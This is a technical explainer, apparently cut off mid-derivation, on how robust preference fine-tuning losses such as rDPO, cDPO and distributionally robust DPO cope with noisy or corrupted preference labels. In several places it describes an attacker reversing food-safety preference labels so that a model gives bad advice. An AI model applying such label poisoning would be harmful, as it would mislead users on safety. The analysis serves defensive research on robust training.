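# Robustness of preference-based fine-tuning to corrupted labels: what the offline and online guarantees establish

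## Preference fine-tuning and the parts of a robustness guarantee

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model, when the model can already write fluent answers and its developers want it to write the ones people would choose. They show annotators, who may be crowdworkers, domain experts or other AI models, two or more responses to the same prompt and record which one each annotator judges better. Each recorded judgement is a preference label. The developers then adjust the model so that the chosen responses become more probable relative to the rejected ones.

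Some preference labels are wrong, so the observed preferences in the data differ from the clean preferences, which are the judgements the developers want the model to learn from. Researchers have designed training objectives to tolerate this difference, and several come with theorems. To understand such a theorem, a reader needs a model of how people choose, a loss function, a description of where the data come from, and a few terms from optimisation.

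### From comparisons to a loss

A user asks a model, "I left cooked rice on the counter overnight. Can I eat it?" Response A warns that bacteria can leave a toxin in the rice that heat does not destroy. Response B is longer and more confident, and recommends reheating the rice thoroughly. An annotator who knows the subject picks A, but one in a hurry may pick B.

The usual statistical account of such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a hidden reward r(x, y) and makes the choice depend on the difference between two rewards:

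P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a reward difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Raising both rewards by the same amount doesn't change the probability.

In the older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a separate reward model to the labels. They then train the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy. "Policy" here means the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses, and the reference policy is the model as it stood before preference training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. The penalised problem has a known solution,

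π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where β sets the strength of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it drops out as soon as one reward is subtracted from another. What remains is the implicit score g(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. The margin m is the first response's score minus the second's, and it is positive when the model favours the first. If the label names the first response as the winner, the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO) is

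−log σ(m) = log(1 + exp(−m)).

Training starts at the reference policy, where every margin is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss is 0.05 at m = 3 and 3.05 at m = −3. The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin has magnitude σ(−m), which is 0.05 at m = 3 and 0.95 at m = −3. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate. But, as *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out, the weighting also gives a wrong label a strong effect when the model already ranks the pair correctly.

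Annotators often rank more than two responses. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a run of choices: the best of all K responses, then the best of those left, and so on. With g₁ to g_K as the scores in ranked order, the ranking has probability

∏ₖ exp(gₖ) / (exp(gₖ) + exp(gₖ₊₁) + … + exp(g_K)), with k running from 1 to K.

Three responses with scores 2, 1 and 0 are ranked in that order with probability 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49. For K = 2, the first factor is exp(g₁) / (exp(g₁) + exp(g₂)) = σ(g₁ − g₂) = σ(m), and the second is 1 because only one response is left to choose. The negative logarithm of their product is the DPO loss. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses the ranking version throughout, so its results cover pairs as a special case.

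### The log-linear policy

Both Wu and colleagues and Li, Gaur and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, prove their theorems for a much simpler object than a neural network. A log-linear policy has the form

π_θ(y | x) = exp(θ · ψ(x, y)) / N_θ(x).

Here ψ(x, y) is a fixed list of numerical features of the response, θ is the list of weights that training adjusts, and N_θ(x) is the sum of exp(θ · ψ(x, y′)) over all possible responses y′. The logarithm of the probability is θ · ψ(x, y) − log N_θ(x). The second term is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels in a margin, just as Z(x) did. The reference policy has the same form with weights θ_ref, and its normalising constant cancels too. That leaves

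m = β (θ − θ_ref) · (ψ(x, y₁) − ψ(x, y₂)).

The margin is therefore affine in θ, meaning a linear function plus a constant. Suppose the rice answers have two features: whether they mention the toxin, and their length in hundreds of words. A is at (1, 1) and B is at (0, 3), so their difference is (1, −2). If β is 1 and training has moved the weights by (2, −0.5), the margin is 2 × 1 + (−0.5) × (−2) = 3.

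A single implicit score is not affine because it contains log N_θ(x), but this term cancels in the DPO and Plackett-Luce losses, which depend only on differences between scores.

### Fixed data and data the model writes

DPO in its original form is an offline method that trains repeatedly on responses and labels collected beforehand. For the rice prompt, the dataset holds A, B and one label. Even if the model has stopped recommending reheating after a thousand updates, training still compares A with B.

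In online training, the current model writes the responses. Early on, it produces responses like A and B, and an annotator, often a reward model standing in for people, picks one. Later, nearly every response includes the warning, and the annotator chooses between one sentence and three paragraphs. Li and colleagues write the probability of drawing a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂ as μ(x) π_θ(y₁ | x) π_θ(y₂ | x), where μ is a fixed distribution over prompts and π_θ is the model with weights θ. Because this probability depends on θ, each update changes the distribution of the data as well as the loss on it.

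A wrong label in an offline dataset corrupts only one comparison, but in online training it can also affect the comparisons collected later. If an annotator is biased toward confident prose, the model learns to write more of it, and the next round of comparisons contains more of it. Li and colleagues give this feedback loop as a reason to study robustness in the online setting separately.

### Three terms from optimisation

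A function is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. For example, u² and log(1 + exp(−u)) are convex, but sin u is not. Where a convex function has a corner, subgradients replace the slope. The subgradients of |u| at u = 0 are all the numbers from −1 to 1. A stationary point is one where the slope, or one of the subgradients, is zero. It need not be a minimum, since (u² − 1)² has a stationary point at u = 0, where its value is 1, although its minimum value is 0.

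Every stationary point of a convex function is a global minimum, but a stationary point of a nonconvex function may be a poor solution. Online objectives are generally not convex, and their theory relies on weak convexity, which allows a limited departure from convexity.

### How often labels are wrong

Papers on robust training often start from the claim that 20% to 40% of preference labels are noisy. Liang and colleagues give that range, citing earlier studies, and count both incorrect and ambiguous preferences as noise. An annotator who misses a false sentence about toxins has made an error, but two careful annotators can disagree without either being mistaken if one wants a single line and the other wants the reasons. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) similarly separates logically inconsistent annotations, which it filters out, from "genuine subjective ambiguity",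 which it tries to model.

Measuring labelling error requires knowing the right answer. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) took pairs of long factual responses, planted factual errors in one response of each pair, and asked three non-experts to judge every pair. About 18% of the judgements were ties. Among the rest, annotators chose the right answer 76.83% of the time, so roughly 23% of the non-tied labels were wrong. They chose the task for its difficulty, so the rate for everyday chat may well be lower.

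Disagreement is at least as common, and most of it has other causes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual annotations behind two public datasets. Annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. Mistakes in the responses contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. A disagreement could have several causes.

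A disagreement rate is a poor estimate of a corruption rate because the Bradley-Terry model predicts disagreement even without corruption. If two responses differ in reward by 2, the higher-reward one wins 88% of the time, and two annotators who follow the model perfectly will still disagree on 21% of such pairs. Ties raise the disagreement rate further. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), where five people judged the same 120 pairs, 63% of the conflicts were between someone who called a tie and someone who picked a winner.

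Some disagreement does not average out, however. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined the MultiPref items on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these items. Jha treats the figure as a lower bound because unanimous items are easier. Hiring more crowdworkers would not bring their majority closer to the experts', and somebody has to decide which group's preferences count as clean.

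Individuals are not fully consistent either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first said "much better" and 58.6% where they had said "slightly better". The sample is small, and some people may have switched to a tie rather than to the other response. They were judging answers to their own queries, so nobody else can supply the correct label.

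Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, go further and argue that some labels record no preference at all. They found an annotator who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. It is hard to say what the clean label for that exchange would be.

AI annotators also make errors. Jha had three open-weight models judge pairs of responses from MultiPref in both orders, and swapping the order reversed their verdicts on between 23.7% and 44.6% of pairs. When a model gives opposite verdicts on the same pair, at least one must be wrong.

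Some studies count the labels that a reward model contradicts, but in any of these conflicts the reward model may be wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) reports 25% for the dialogue dataset HH-RLHF and 20% for the summarisation dataset TL;DR, and *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that a reward model agreed with only 70–80% of the recorded winners in four widely used datasets. Curated datasets can also look cleaner than the judgements that went into them, because filtering removes honest disagreement along with error. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report an agreement score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They had collected three to five judgements per pair, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped the pair if even those lay far apart.

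Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that a larger dataset reduces uncertainty about prompts and responses, but that subjectivity and inconsistency in the labels persist. They therefore argue for building robustness into the loss.

### Four questions to ask of a guarantee

Wu and colleagues' offline theorem bounds the robust training loss, which is the worst average loss an adversary can cause by moving the label distribution up to a radius ρ from the observed labels. A developer would rather know the clean loss, which is the ordinary loss under the clean preferences. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) addresses the clean loss by showing that, if the probability of a flip is known for each example, minimising its corrected loss on corrupted data gives the same answer as minimising the ordinary loss on clean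 data. Neither loss directly measures how good the policy's responses are, and the gap can be wide. If ρ = 1, for example, the adversary may replace every label and the reference policy minimises the robust loss, so an algorithm can reach the global optimum without learning anything.

Wu and colleagues' offline guarantee is for a global optimum. Their online guarantee, like Li and colleagues', establishes only approximate stationarity, measured on a smoothed version of the objective. In both kinds of result, the complexity grows like 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The results are not equally strong, however, because ε is a gap in loss offline and a squared gradient norm in Li and colleagues' theorem.

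In these theorems, "samples" usually means draws by the algorithm, counted as the number of steps multiplied by the number of examples per step. With ε = 0.001, 1/ε² is a million draws, ignoring constants. An offline algorithm can make that many draws in a hundred passes over a dataset of 10,000 labelled pairs, so the bound is not an estimate of how many labels to collect. It is much closer to one in the online setting, where each draw needs new responses and a new label.

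Both central papers assume a log-linear policy, a finite set of responses, and bounded features and weights. Li and colleagues also assume that the observed labels follow a Bradley-Terry model and that the objective without the adversary is smooth. They require every label probability to lie between δ and 1 − δ, with ρ smaller than δ, so that the adversary cannot push a probability outside 0 to 1. The limit on ρ can be restrictive. If the largest reward difference is 3, the most lopsided comparison splits about 95 to 5, so ρ must stay below 0.05. Flipping that comparison's label 23% of the time, the error rate in Findeis and colleagues' factual task, would move its probability by about 0.21, which is above that limit.

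## Kinds of label corruption and which ones a worst-case set contains

A worst-case objective is the largest loss over a set of label distributions around the observed one. If the set contains the clean distribution, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the clean loss, and a developer can lower that bound by minimizing the worst-case loss. The bound may not hold if the clean distribution is outside the set, and whether it is outside depends on how the labels were corrupted.

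For one prompt and two responses, let P be the clean probability that the first response wins, and let Q be the observed probability, meaning the share of recorded labels that would favor the first response if a very large number were collected. A corruption model describes how P becomes Q. An adversary's set, also called an ambiguity set or uncertainty set, contains the values near Q that the adversary may use.

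Suppose a company collects 10,000 comparisons. The labels might be corrupted in several ways. Annotators who click at random might produce a fifth of them. Hurried annotators might choose the longer answer, without reading either, on a fifth of the comparisons. Or every annotator might do the job properly, and then someone who wants the model to give bad advice on food safety might reverse 100 labels on that subject.

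Random clicking gives Q = 0.8P + 0.1. Length bias gives Q = 0.8P when the first response is the shorter one and Q = 0.8P + 0.2 when it is the longer one. The attack gives Q = 1 − P on the comparisons it alters and Q = P on the rest. If people prefer the shorter of two answers by 55% to 45%, its observed share is 54% under random clicking, 44% under length bias and 45% if the comparison is attacked. Random clicking weakens the preference but doesn't reverse it, so enough labels will still show which answer people prefer. Length bias reverses the preference in this example, and more labels from the same annotators would only strengthen the evidence for the wrong answer.

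### Flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that chance flips every label with the same probability ε, below 1/2, and that the developer knows ε. The first response gets a recorded win either because it won and no flip followed, or because it lost and a flip followed:

Q = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P.

Subtracting 1/2 from both sides gives Q − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(P − 1/2). Flips therefore multiply every preference's distance from an even split by 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.2, a 90% preference becomes 74%. At ε = 1/2 this multiplier is zero, so Q is 1/2 whatever P was. The labels then have the same distribution whether everyone prefers A or everyone prefers B, so no method can learn the preference from them.

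For ε below 0.5, the developer can solve for the clean probability, P = (Q − ε) / (1 − 2ε). Dividing by 1 − 2ε also magnifies sampling error, by a factor of 1.7 at ε = 0.2 and 10 at ε = 0.45. At ε = 0.45, the developer needs roughly a hundred times as many labels for the same precision. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 0.05 and 0.2, while papers on robust training often cite a range of 0.2 to 0.4.

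Random clicking fits this noise model. Half of random clicks land on the response the annotator would have chosen anyway, so 20% random clicking is the same as ε = 0.1. Ordinary DPO does not correct for the flips. Liang and colleagues prove that the model minimising the DPO loss on flipped labels reproduces Q instead of P, an error of 2ε|P − 1/2|, which is zero for evenly matched responses and never exceeds ε.

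The assumption that the flip rate ε is known matters a great deal. An observed 74% could be a clean 74% with no flips or a clean 90% with ε = 0.2, and collecting more labels on the same comparison would not show which. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues tune ε by cross-validation. Developers do know the rate in one setting, randomized response, because they add the flips themselves. To protect annotators' privacy, software flips each label with a fixed probability before storing it. Zhou, Wu and colleagues point out in *SquareχPO* that this is mathematically the same as random label noise.

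Xu and colleagues let the flip probability vary from one example to the next. They keep the formula but replace ε with a rate that a logistic function computes from the two responses' lengths, how predictable their text is to the language model, and their implicit scores. They include length because long answers are tiring to read and may cause more mistakes. The inputs are averages and absolute differences, so the rate doesn't depend on the order of the two responses or on which one won.

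Because of this symmetry, Q always lies between P and 1 − P. A model of this kind can represent a tired annotator, but often not one who likes long answers. If two responses are equally good, P is 1/2 and Q is also 1/2 at any flip rate, whereas length bias raises the longer response's probability to 60%. In the 55-to-45 example, flips can produce only values between 45% and 55%, but length bias gives 44%. The attack fits the formula, with a rate of 1 on the 100 reversed labels and 0 elsewhere. But the method can find those labels only if they differ from the rest in length, predictability or score, which a careful attacker would avoid.

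### Huber contamination and attacks

A more general model comes from the statistician Peter Huber's work in 1964. In the version that Zhou and colleagues use, each label independently comes from the clean distribution with probability 1 − α and from some other distribution with probability α, where α is at most 1/2. Nobody knows the other distribution, and it may differ from one comparison to the next. If it gives the first response a probability B of winning, then

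Q = (1 − α)P + αB.

Random flips at rate ε are the special case of Huber contamination with α = ε and B = 1 − P. Length bias is the case with α = 0.2 and B equal to 1 when the first response is longer and 0 when it is shorter. Unlike random flips, Huber contamination can push every comparison in a harmful direction.

It also matters whether contamination happens before or after labels are randomized for privacy. Suppose software flips 25% of labels for privacy, so that undoing the flips doubles any error introduced after them. Contamination with α = 0.05 can then move the recovered probability by at most 5 percentage points if it happens before the flips, but by up to 7.5 if it happens after. Zhou and colleagues' performance bounds are likewise worse when corruption follows the privacy step.

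Huber contamination still does not describe the attack on food-safety labels, because its corruption occurs at random. With α = 0.01, it cannot lower a 90% preference below 89.1%, but the attack lowers it to 10%. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, consider a less restricted attacker, who inspects the finished dataset and then changes up to a fraction ε of its records in any way, including editing the responses as well as the labels.

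An attacker who chooses which records to corrupt can concentrate the errors on one topic. If the 10,000 comparisons include 150 on food safety, an attacker with a budget of 1% can reverse two thirds of them. Independent contamination at the same rate would affect one or two. This is the broadest of the four models, because an attacker with a big enough budget could also imitate the random clickers or the annotators who favor longer responses.

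Mandal and colleagues also call their model Huber contamination. A theorem about "Huber contamination" may therefore concern either labels that go wrong independently or an attacker who has read the whole dataset, and readers can tell which only from the formal definition.

### A band around the observed probability

The remaining definitions describe what the adversary in a training objective may do, regardless of what happened to the labels. Li and colleagues let the adversary choose any preference probability within ρ of the observed one, for every prompt and pair of responses. This set contains the clean preferences if |P − Q| is at most ρ on every comparison.

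For random flips, |P − Q| = 2ε|P − 1/2| ≤ ε, so the band contains the clean probability whenever ρ ≥ ε. For Huber contamination, |P − Q| = α|B − P|, so ρ = α is enough, and this also covers length bias. Li and colleagues use a bias of this sort in their experiment. They start with clean preferences and shift the observed probabilities, by up to a known amount, towards responses with a higher redundancy score wherever that score conflicts with the true reward.

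Their theorem also requires ρ to be below the smallest observed probability of winning. The two requirements are usually compatible when flips are uniform, because the flips pull the observed probabilities away from 0 and 1. With ε = 0.1 and clean preferences no more lopsided than 95 to 5, the band requires ρ of at least 0.09 and the theorem requires ρ below 0.14. This range shrinks as the clean preferences approach certainty. If P = 1, the observed probability is 0.9, so the band requires ρ of at least 0.1 while the theorem requires ρ below 0.1. When a clean preference is deterministic, no ρ meets both requirements at any flip rate.

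Uneven corruption is harder to cover. If careful annotators label part of the dataset and record even one 95-to-5 comparison correctly, ρ must stay below 0.05 for every comparison. That is too small to cover other 95-to-5 comparisons whose probabilities random clickers have moved by 0.09. The attack is harder still to cover, because reversing a comparison moves its probability by |2P − 1|, which is 0.8 for a 90% preference. Under the limit on ρ, the band can contain a reversed comparison's clean value only if the clean split was closer than two to one.

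Uniform flips also break Li and colleagues' assumption that the observed preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model. For example, if three responses have rewards 4, 2 and 0, each beats the next 88% of the time, and the best beats the worst 98% of the time. Flips at ε = 0.2 lower these figures to 73% and 79%, but under a Bradley-Terry model, if each response beats the next 73% of the time, the best should beat the worst 88% of the time. Finding the worst label distribution within the band does not require the Bradley-Terry assumption, because that calculation treats each comparison separately.

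A band that contains the clean value is still symmetric about the observed one. If length bias has raised the preference for a longer answer from 50% to 60%, a band with ρ = 0.1 runs from 50% to 70%. The definition does not identify length as the source of the error, so the adversary can exaggerate the bias as easily as remove it. Li and colleagues warn that a set centred on biased feedback may preserve or amplify undesirable preferences.

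### A ball around each recorded label

Wu and colleagues define a separate adversary's set around each recorded ranking. They measure distance by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. Because a recorded ranking is a single definite outcome, its total-variation distance from any distribution is one minus the probability that distribution gives it. A ball of radius ρ therefore contains every distribution that gives the recorded ranking a probability of at least 1 − ρ, and the adversary may assign the remaining probability to any outcomes.

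With two responses, a label that names the first one can become any winning probability from 1 − ρ to 1, and a label that names the second can become any from 0 to ρ. The training loss averages over labels, so what matters is the average of these choices. A share Q of the labels names the first response. The average can therefore take any value from (1 − ρ)Q to (1 − ρ)Q + ρ, which is to say any mixture

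(1 − ρ)Q + ρB, with B between 0 and 1.

Suppose that everyone prefers the first response, so P = 1, and that flips at rate ε have reduced Q to 1 − ε. The largest value the adversary can reach is 1 − (1 − ρ)ε, which is below 1 whenever ε > 0 and ρ < 1. Once any labels have flipped, the ball therefore excludes a deterministic clean preference unless the adversary may replace every label. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, the largest value is 0.91.

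A smaller radius is enough when preferences are less certain. If P is above Q, the ball contains P when ρ is at least (P − Q) / (1 − Q). The next table gives the smallest sufficient radius for flips at ε = 0.1.

| Clean probability | Observed probability | Smallest ρ for the band | Smallest ρ for the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.580 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 | 0.660 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 0.90 | 0.820 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
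| 0.95 | 0.860 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.892 | 0.098 | 0.91 |
| 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The last entry for the band ignores Li and colleagues' limit on ρ, which would rule it out.

Wu and colleagues' ball does badly in the lower rows because it reverses the mixture in Huber's model. In Huber's model, the observed preferences are a mixture of clean preferences and something bad, whereas each candidate for the clean preferences in the ball is a mixture of the observed preferences and something else. Recovering the clean preferences requires subtracting the bad part, which adding more to the mixture cannot do.

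The same holds for longer rankings. If the clean ranking of four responses is certain but only 90% of the labels record it, no mixture with ρ below 1 can raise its share to 100%. Total variation also ignores how similar two rankings are. Swapping two nearly tied responses in the middle of a definite ranking moves it a distance of 1, the same distance as reversing the whole list. Wu and colleagues test mild corruptions, which swap the closest neighbours in some rankings, and severe ones, which promote a lower-ranked response to first place in others, but the set does not distinguish between them.

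The ball instead suits cases where the recorded labels are more definite than people's actual preferences. Wu and colleagues cite near-ties as one reason for their method, and the table's first row shows that a small radius can be enough to cover them.

Exclusion can break the ceiling on the clean loss only for some policies. If a policy already favours the response people prefer, moving the labels further towards that response lowers its loss, so its clean loss is below even the observed loss. The ceiling can fail for a policy that favours the wrong response, which is the case a developer would most want to guard against.

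### Sets around the whole dataset

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) defines the worst-case set around the joint distribution of prompts, responses and labels. It mainly addresses models that are trained on one population's preferences and then serve another. A single limit applies to the total change in the distribution, so the adversary can change some parts of it more than others.

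They measure the budget in two ways. One is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, under the adversary's distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the adversary's probability and the observed one. It is infinite if the adversary gives any probability to a record that has zero probability in the observed distribution. When the observed distribution is the list of collected records, the adversary can therefore only reweight those records. After the attack on food-safety labels, this adversary could drop the 100 reversed records with a KL divergence of −log 0.99, or about 0.01, but could not restore the correct labels.

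The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must move between records to turn one distribution into another, given a chosen distance between records. It allows new records. If changing a label counts as a distance of 1 and the Wasserstein distance averages these changes, restoring all 100 labels amounts to a distance of 0.01. The adversary could also use the budget to edit the responses. Wu and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic that instead applies total variation to the joint distribution, prompts included. If only the labels have changed, the total-variation distance between the clean and observed distributions is the average of |P − Q| over all comparisons.

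The average understates the attack. In the following table, every clean preference is 90 to 10, and in the length-bias column the better answer is always the shorter one. Each entry is the smallest radius at which the set contains the clean preferences, calculated from the probabilities P and Q rather than from a finite list of labels.

| Adversary's set | Random clicking (20%) | Length bias (20%) | 1% of comparisons reversed |
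|---|---|---|---|
| Band around each probability | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Ball around each label | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Total variation, whole distribution | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.008 |
| KL, whole distribution | 0.025 | 0.098 | 0.018 |

KL divergence uses a different scale, so its row is not comparable with the others. The first and third rows use the same distance, because for a single label with two possible values, total variation is |P − Q| and, as Li and colleagues note, so is the Wasserstein distance. The two sets can still contain different corruptions, because the band limits this distance on every comparison, while the set around the whole distribution limits only its average.

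Because only the average corruption is limited, a radius of 0.08, just enough to cover random clicking, also lets the adversary completely reverse 1,000 of the 10,000 comparisons. A developer who chose this radius to guard against careless annotators would be training against a much more dangerous adversary.

These definitions can contradict one another even when their parameters are equal. Suppose a comparison has an observed probability of 82% and every definition's parameter is 0.1. Under random flips, the clean probability is exactly 90%. Huber contamination allows anything from 80% to 91%, and the band allows 72% to 92%. The ball around each label allows 74% to 84%, which excludes the flip model's 90%. An attacker who could alter a tenth of the dataset might have chosen every label on this comparison, in which case the clean probability could be anything. Because "robust to corruption"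 can refer to any of these incompatible guarantees, a developer who wants to rely on one has to know which kind of corruption is in the data.

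## Robust losses in closed form, and the opposite directions in which they push

For a pair of responses, each of the main robust losses is the DPO loss plus a short correction. On the same noisy comparison, a loss that undoes random label flips makes the model more confident than ordinary DPO would, while a loss that guards against an adversary makes it less confident.

Let m be the margin in favour of the recorded winner, and let L(m) = log(1 + exp(−m)) be the DPO loss. If the annotator had named the other response, the margin would have the opposite sign and the loss would be L(−m). Taking the factor exp(m) out of 1 + exp(m) shows that

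L(−m) = L(m) + m.

Reversing a label therefore changes the loss by exactly the margin. All the pairwise corrections follow from this identity.

### Undoing flips and smoothing labels

Take random flips at a known rate ε. Let m₀ be the margin in favour of the response that won before any flip. The recorded margin m equals m₀ if the label survived and −m₀ if it flipped, so the DPO loss averages

(1 − ε)L(m₀) + εL(−m₀) = L(m₀) + εm₀.

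Flips thus add εm₀ to the loss, which penalizes confidence in the right answer. As a result, ordinary DPO learns smaller margins than it would with clean labels.

A developer who wants to cancel the charge cannot subtract εm₀ directly, because nobody knows which labels flipped. But the recorded margin averages (1 − ε)m₀ − εm₀ = (1 − 2ε)m₀, so subtracting ε/(1 − 2ε) times the recorded margin removes the right amount on average. The result is the loss that Chowdhury and colleagues call robust DPO, or rDPO:

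L(m) − εm / (1 − 2ε).

They write it as [(1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m)] / (1 − 2ε), which the identity reduces to the same expression. Its average over the flips equals the clean DPO loss for every setting of the model's weights, so it is an unbiased estimate of that loss throughout training.

Label smoothing starts from a different thought. If a label has a chance ε of being wrong, the developer can train as though the recorded winner had won with probability 1 − ε:

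(1 − ε)L(m) + εL(−m) = L(m) + εm.

Chowdhury and colleagues trace this loss to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, who called it conservative DPO (cDPO). Flipped labels already add a penalty on confidence, and cDPO's correction adds a second penalty of the same form.

Chowdhury and colleagues also compare cDPO with an exact treatment of flips. Under the flip model, the recorded winner wins with probability (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m), and the negative logarithm of that probability is the exact loss. Because the logarithm is concave, cDPO is an upper bound on this loss. They reject both losses because neither averages to the clean DPO loss. That objection is stronger against cDPO, because with enough labels, minimising the exact loss still recovers the clean preference, even though its value differs from the clean loss, while minimising cDPO does not. The drawback of the exact loss is that it levels off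 at both ends, so it is not convex in m.

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) derives the policy that ordinary DPO reaches on noisy labels, shows how to recover the unbiased policy from it, and builds that conversion into a loss.

cDPO and rDPO are easy to confuse. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes cDPO as turning hard labels into soft ones and rDPO as a debiased weighted loss. But *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) defines rDPO with the smoothing formula, which has a plus sign where rDPO should have a minus. If people prefer a response by 90% to 10% and a fifth of the labels flip, the trained model gives that response a 64% chance of winning with the plus sign and a 90% chance with the minus sign.

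In each gradient step, DPO pushes the recorded winner's margin m up with weight σ(−m). Chowdhury and colleagues show that rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to this weight and cDPO subtracts ε from it. When ε = 0.2 and the margin is already 3, DPO pushes the margin up with weight 0.05 and rDPO with weight 0.38, while cDPO pushes it down with weight 0.15. If the label was flipped, rDPO also pushes harder than DPO in the wrong direction, and it relies on the unflipped majority to outweigh the mistake.

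That reliance makes rDPO noisy. Chowdhury and colleagues' variance formula implies that flips give the loss on one label a standard deviation of two thirds of the margin at ε = 0.2 and about five times the margin at ε = 0.45.

The correction can also leave the loss with no lower bound. For a single label, L(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε) keeps falling as m grows, and only opposing labels on the same or similar comparisons stop it. Many datasets have one label per pair, so a model flexible enough to set each margin separately could lower this loss without limit. Chowdhury and colleagues' theory rules that out by bounding the weights. DPO also drives the margin of a lone label to infinity, but its loss never falls below zero.

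cDPO stops at log((1 − ε)/ε), or 1.39 at ε = 0.2, where the model gives the recorded winner an 80% chance. For a lone label this can be exactly right. Suppose everyone agrees on the better response and, before seeing any label, the developer thinks either one equally likely to be it. After one label, the recorded winner is the better response with probability 1 − ε. The case for smoothing weakens once a comparison has many labels, because some of them already disagree and the doubt is in the data.

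### The worst case within a band

The adversary in Li and colleagues' band may choose any probability p within ρ of the observed Q. To see what it chooses, let m now be the margin in favour of the first response, whichever response a label names. The average loss under p is

pL(m) + (1 − p)L(−m) = L(−m) − pm.

For a fixed model this is a straight line in p, and a straight line reaches its highest point on an interval at one of the ends. If m is positive, the line slopes down and the adversary picks Q − ρ, which raises the loss by ρm. If m is negative, the adversary picks Q + ρ and raises the loss by −ρm. Either way, the model's loss goes up by ρ times the size of its margin:

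QL(m) + (1 − Q)L(−m) + ρ|m|.

Since |m| is the same whichever response won, the correction for each label is also ρ|m|.

The band limits each comparison separately, so the adversary can maximize the loss on each one separately, and the full objective is the nominal objective plus ρ times the average of |m|. Li and colleagues write the extra term as λR(θ), where λ = ρβ and R(θ) is the average absolute margin before multiplication by β. The average is over responses generated by the current model, but the argument still holds because the adversary changes only the labels. Li and colleagues point out that the decomposition requires only well-defined likelihood ratios, so it also holds for neural networks. They assume a log-linear policy to make the margin affine in the weights for their later theorems.

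An adversary that picks the preference for each comparison separately will usually produce a set of preferences that no reward function fits. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) limits the pessimism by maximising the model's improvement under the worst case in a family of plausible reward models, such as those sufficiently consistent with the annotated data.

Kim and colleagues also treat each comparison separately, but the width of their band depends on Q. Their adversary may move the probability by up to √(ρQ(1 − Q)), a bound that is largest when annotators are evenly split and zero when they are unanimous, as long as the result stays between 0 and 1. The same endpoint argument gives a penalty equal to the distance moved times |m|. If the data contain one yes-or-no label per pair, Q is 0 or 1, the width is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. The method therefore needs several votes per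 pair or a judge that reports a probability. When neither is available, they suggest smoothing the labels first.

### The worst case for a ranking

In Wu and colleagues' ball, the recorded ranking of K responses keeps a probability of at least 1 − ρ. Moving a probability t to some other ranking changes the average loss by t times the difference between the two rankings' losses. The adversary does best by moving the full ρ to the ranking with the highest loss. Writing ℓ for the Plackett-Luce loss, this gives

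robust loss = (1 − ρ) × ℓ(recorded ranking) + ρ × (largest ℓ over all rankings).

If the recorded ranking already has the highest loss, the adversary gains nothing and the robust loss equals the nominal one.

Wu and colleagues prove that the ranking with the largest loss always lists the responses from the lowest implicit score to the highest. A computer can therefore find it by sorting the K responses, which takes on the order of K log K steps, instead of checking every possible ranking. Four responses have 24 possible rankings, and ten have about 3.6 million.

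The proof needs only swaps of neighbours. With g₁ to g_K as the scores in ranked order, the loss is

ℓ = −(g₁ + … + g_K) + log S₁ + … + log S_K, where Sₖ = exp(gₖ) + … + exp(g_K).

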